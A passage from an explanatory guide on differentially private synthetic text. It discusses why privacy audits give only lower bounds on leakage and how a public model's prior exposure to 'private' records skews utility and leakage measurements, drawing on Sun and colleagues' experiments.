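An audit can establish only a lower bound on how much a pipeline leaks. If the auditor gets only 55 guesses right, the data may be safe or the attack may be weak. Sun and colleagues estimated ε with a model that uses only pairs of neighbouring words, which might catch a copied sentence but would probably miss a paraphrase of Dana's story about her brother. The result can also depend on the choice of attack. On classifiers trained on artificial financial news without DP, two attacks reached an AUC of 0.60 and a third got 0.49, so an auditor who had tried only the third would have reported no leak.

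Small audits can also miss rare but severe leaks. Suppose a bug publishes Dana's trajectory in full in one run out of 1,000. An audit of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, and checking a δ of one in a million would take an impractical number of runs. An audit in which each key appears once doesn't measure the leakage of a key that appears in thousands of trajectories.

Audits are still worth doing, particularly at the privacy levels people use in practice. Ponomareva and colleagues call the guarantee strong for ε up to 1 and reasonable for ε up to 10, but strongly encourage audits when ε is between 1 and 10. Above 10, they consider the guarantee vacuous by itself. At ε = 10, an attacker who starts out 50% sure of a guess could in theory become 99.995% sure, so reassurance has to come mostly from evidence that real attacks do much worse.

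### When the public model has already seen the data

All the generators in Sun and colleagues' study start from a model trained on public text. If that text contains some of the "private" records, both usefulness and leakage become harder to measure.

A generator may seem to have learned from the private records when they were already in its pretraining data. Access to the posts about drug side effects requires a signed agreement, yet Sun and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of them appear in an open collection of web text similar to the Llama models' training data. Across their datasets, more overlap went with a higher best MAUVE score under DP (rank correlation 0.76). But the datasets also differ in other ways. The posts are very short, which makes them both easier to imitate and more likely to appear word for word on the web.

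Sun and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They divided sentences from cancer research into 5,360 that the model had seen and 4,299 that they could not find in its training data. They built private datasets of 4,000 sentences with different mixtures of the two, trained 303 generators at ε = 4, and measured what fraction of the benefit of real data a classifier got from the artificial sentences. This fraction was about 39 to 44% when none of the private sentences had been seen. It was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when all of them had, depending on the classifier and how they summarised its runs. So contamination inflated the results only slightly, though it could matter more for longer records or larger models, which they didn't test.

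Published results on famous datasets are probably somewhat optimistic for the shop, because its own refund policy and internal tools won't be in any public model's training data unless an employee has posted them online.

Contamination can mislead a leakage test in either direction. Suppose a local newspaper wrote about Dana's lighthouse and the public model learned the story. The generator may then print it even if the shop removes her trajectory from the logs. An auditor who searches the output for her details would report a leak that didn't come from the logs. But a membership test might find nothing, because the story is equally likely to appear whether or not her trajectory is in the data. Sun and colleagues found that attacks tended to do better on datasets with more overlap, and suggest that private training may reinforce records the model has already seen.

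The DP guarantee doesn't cover these details, because it limits only what including Dana's trajectory in the private logs adds. It does little for her if the synthetic data describe her anyway. The shop could at least check which details the public model can already produce by prompting it without any private data and searching its output for them.
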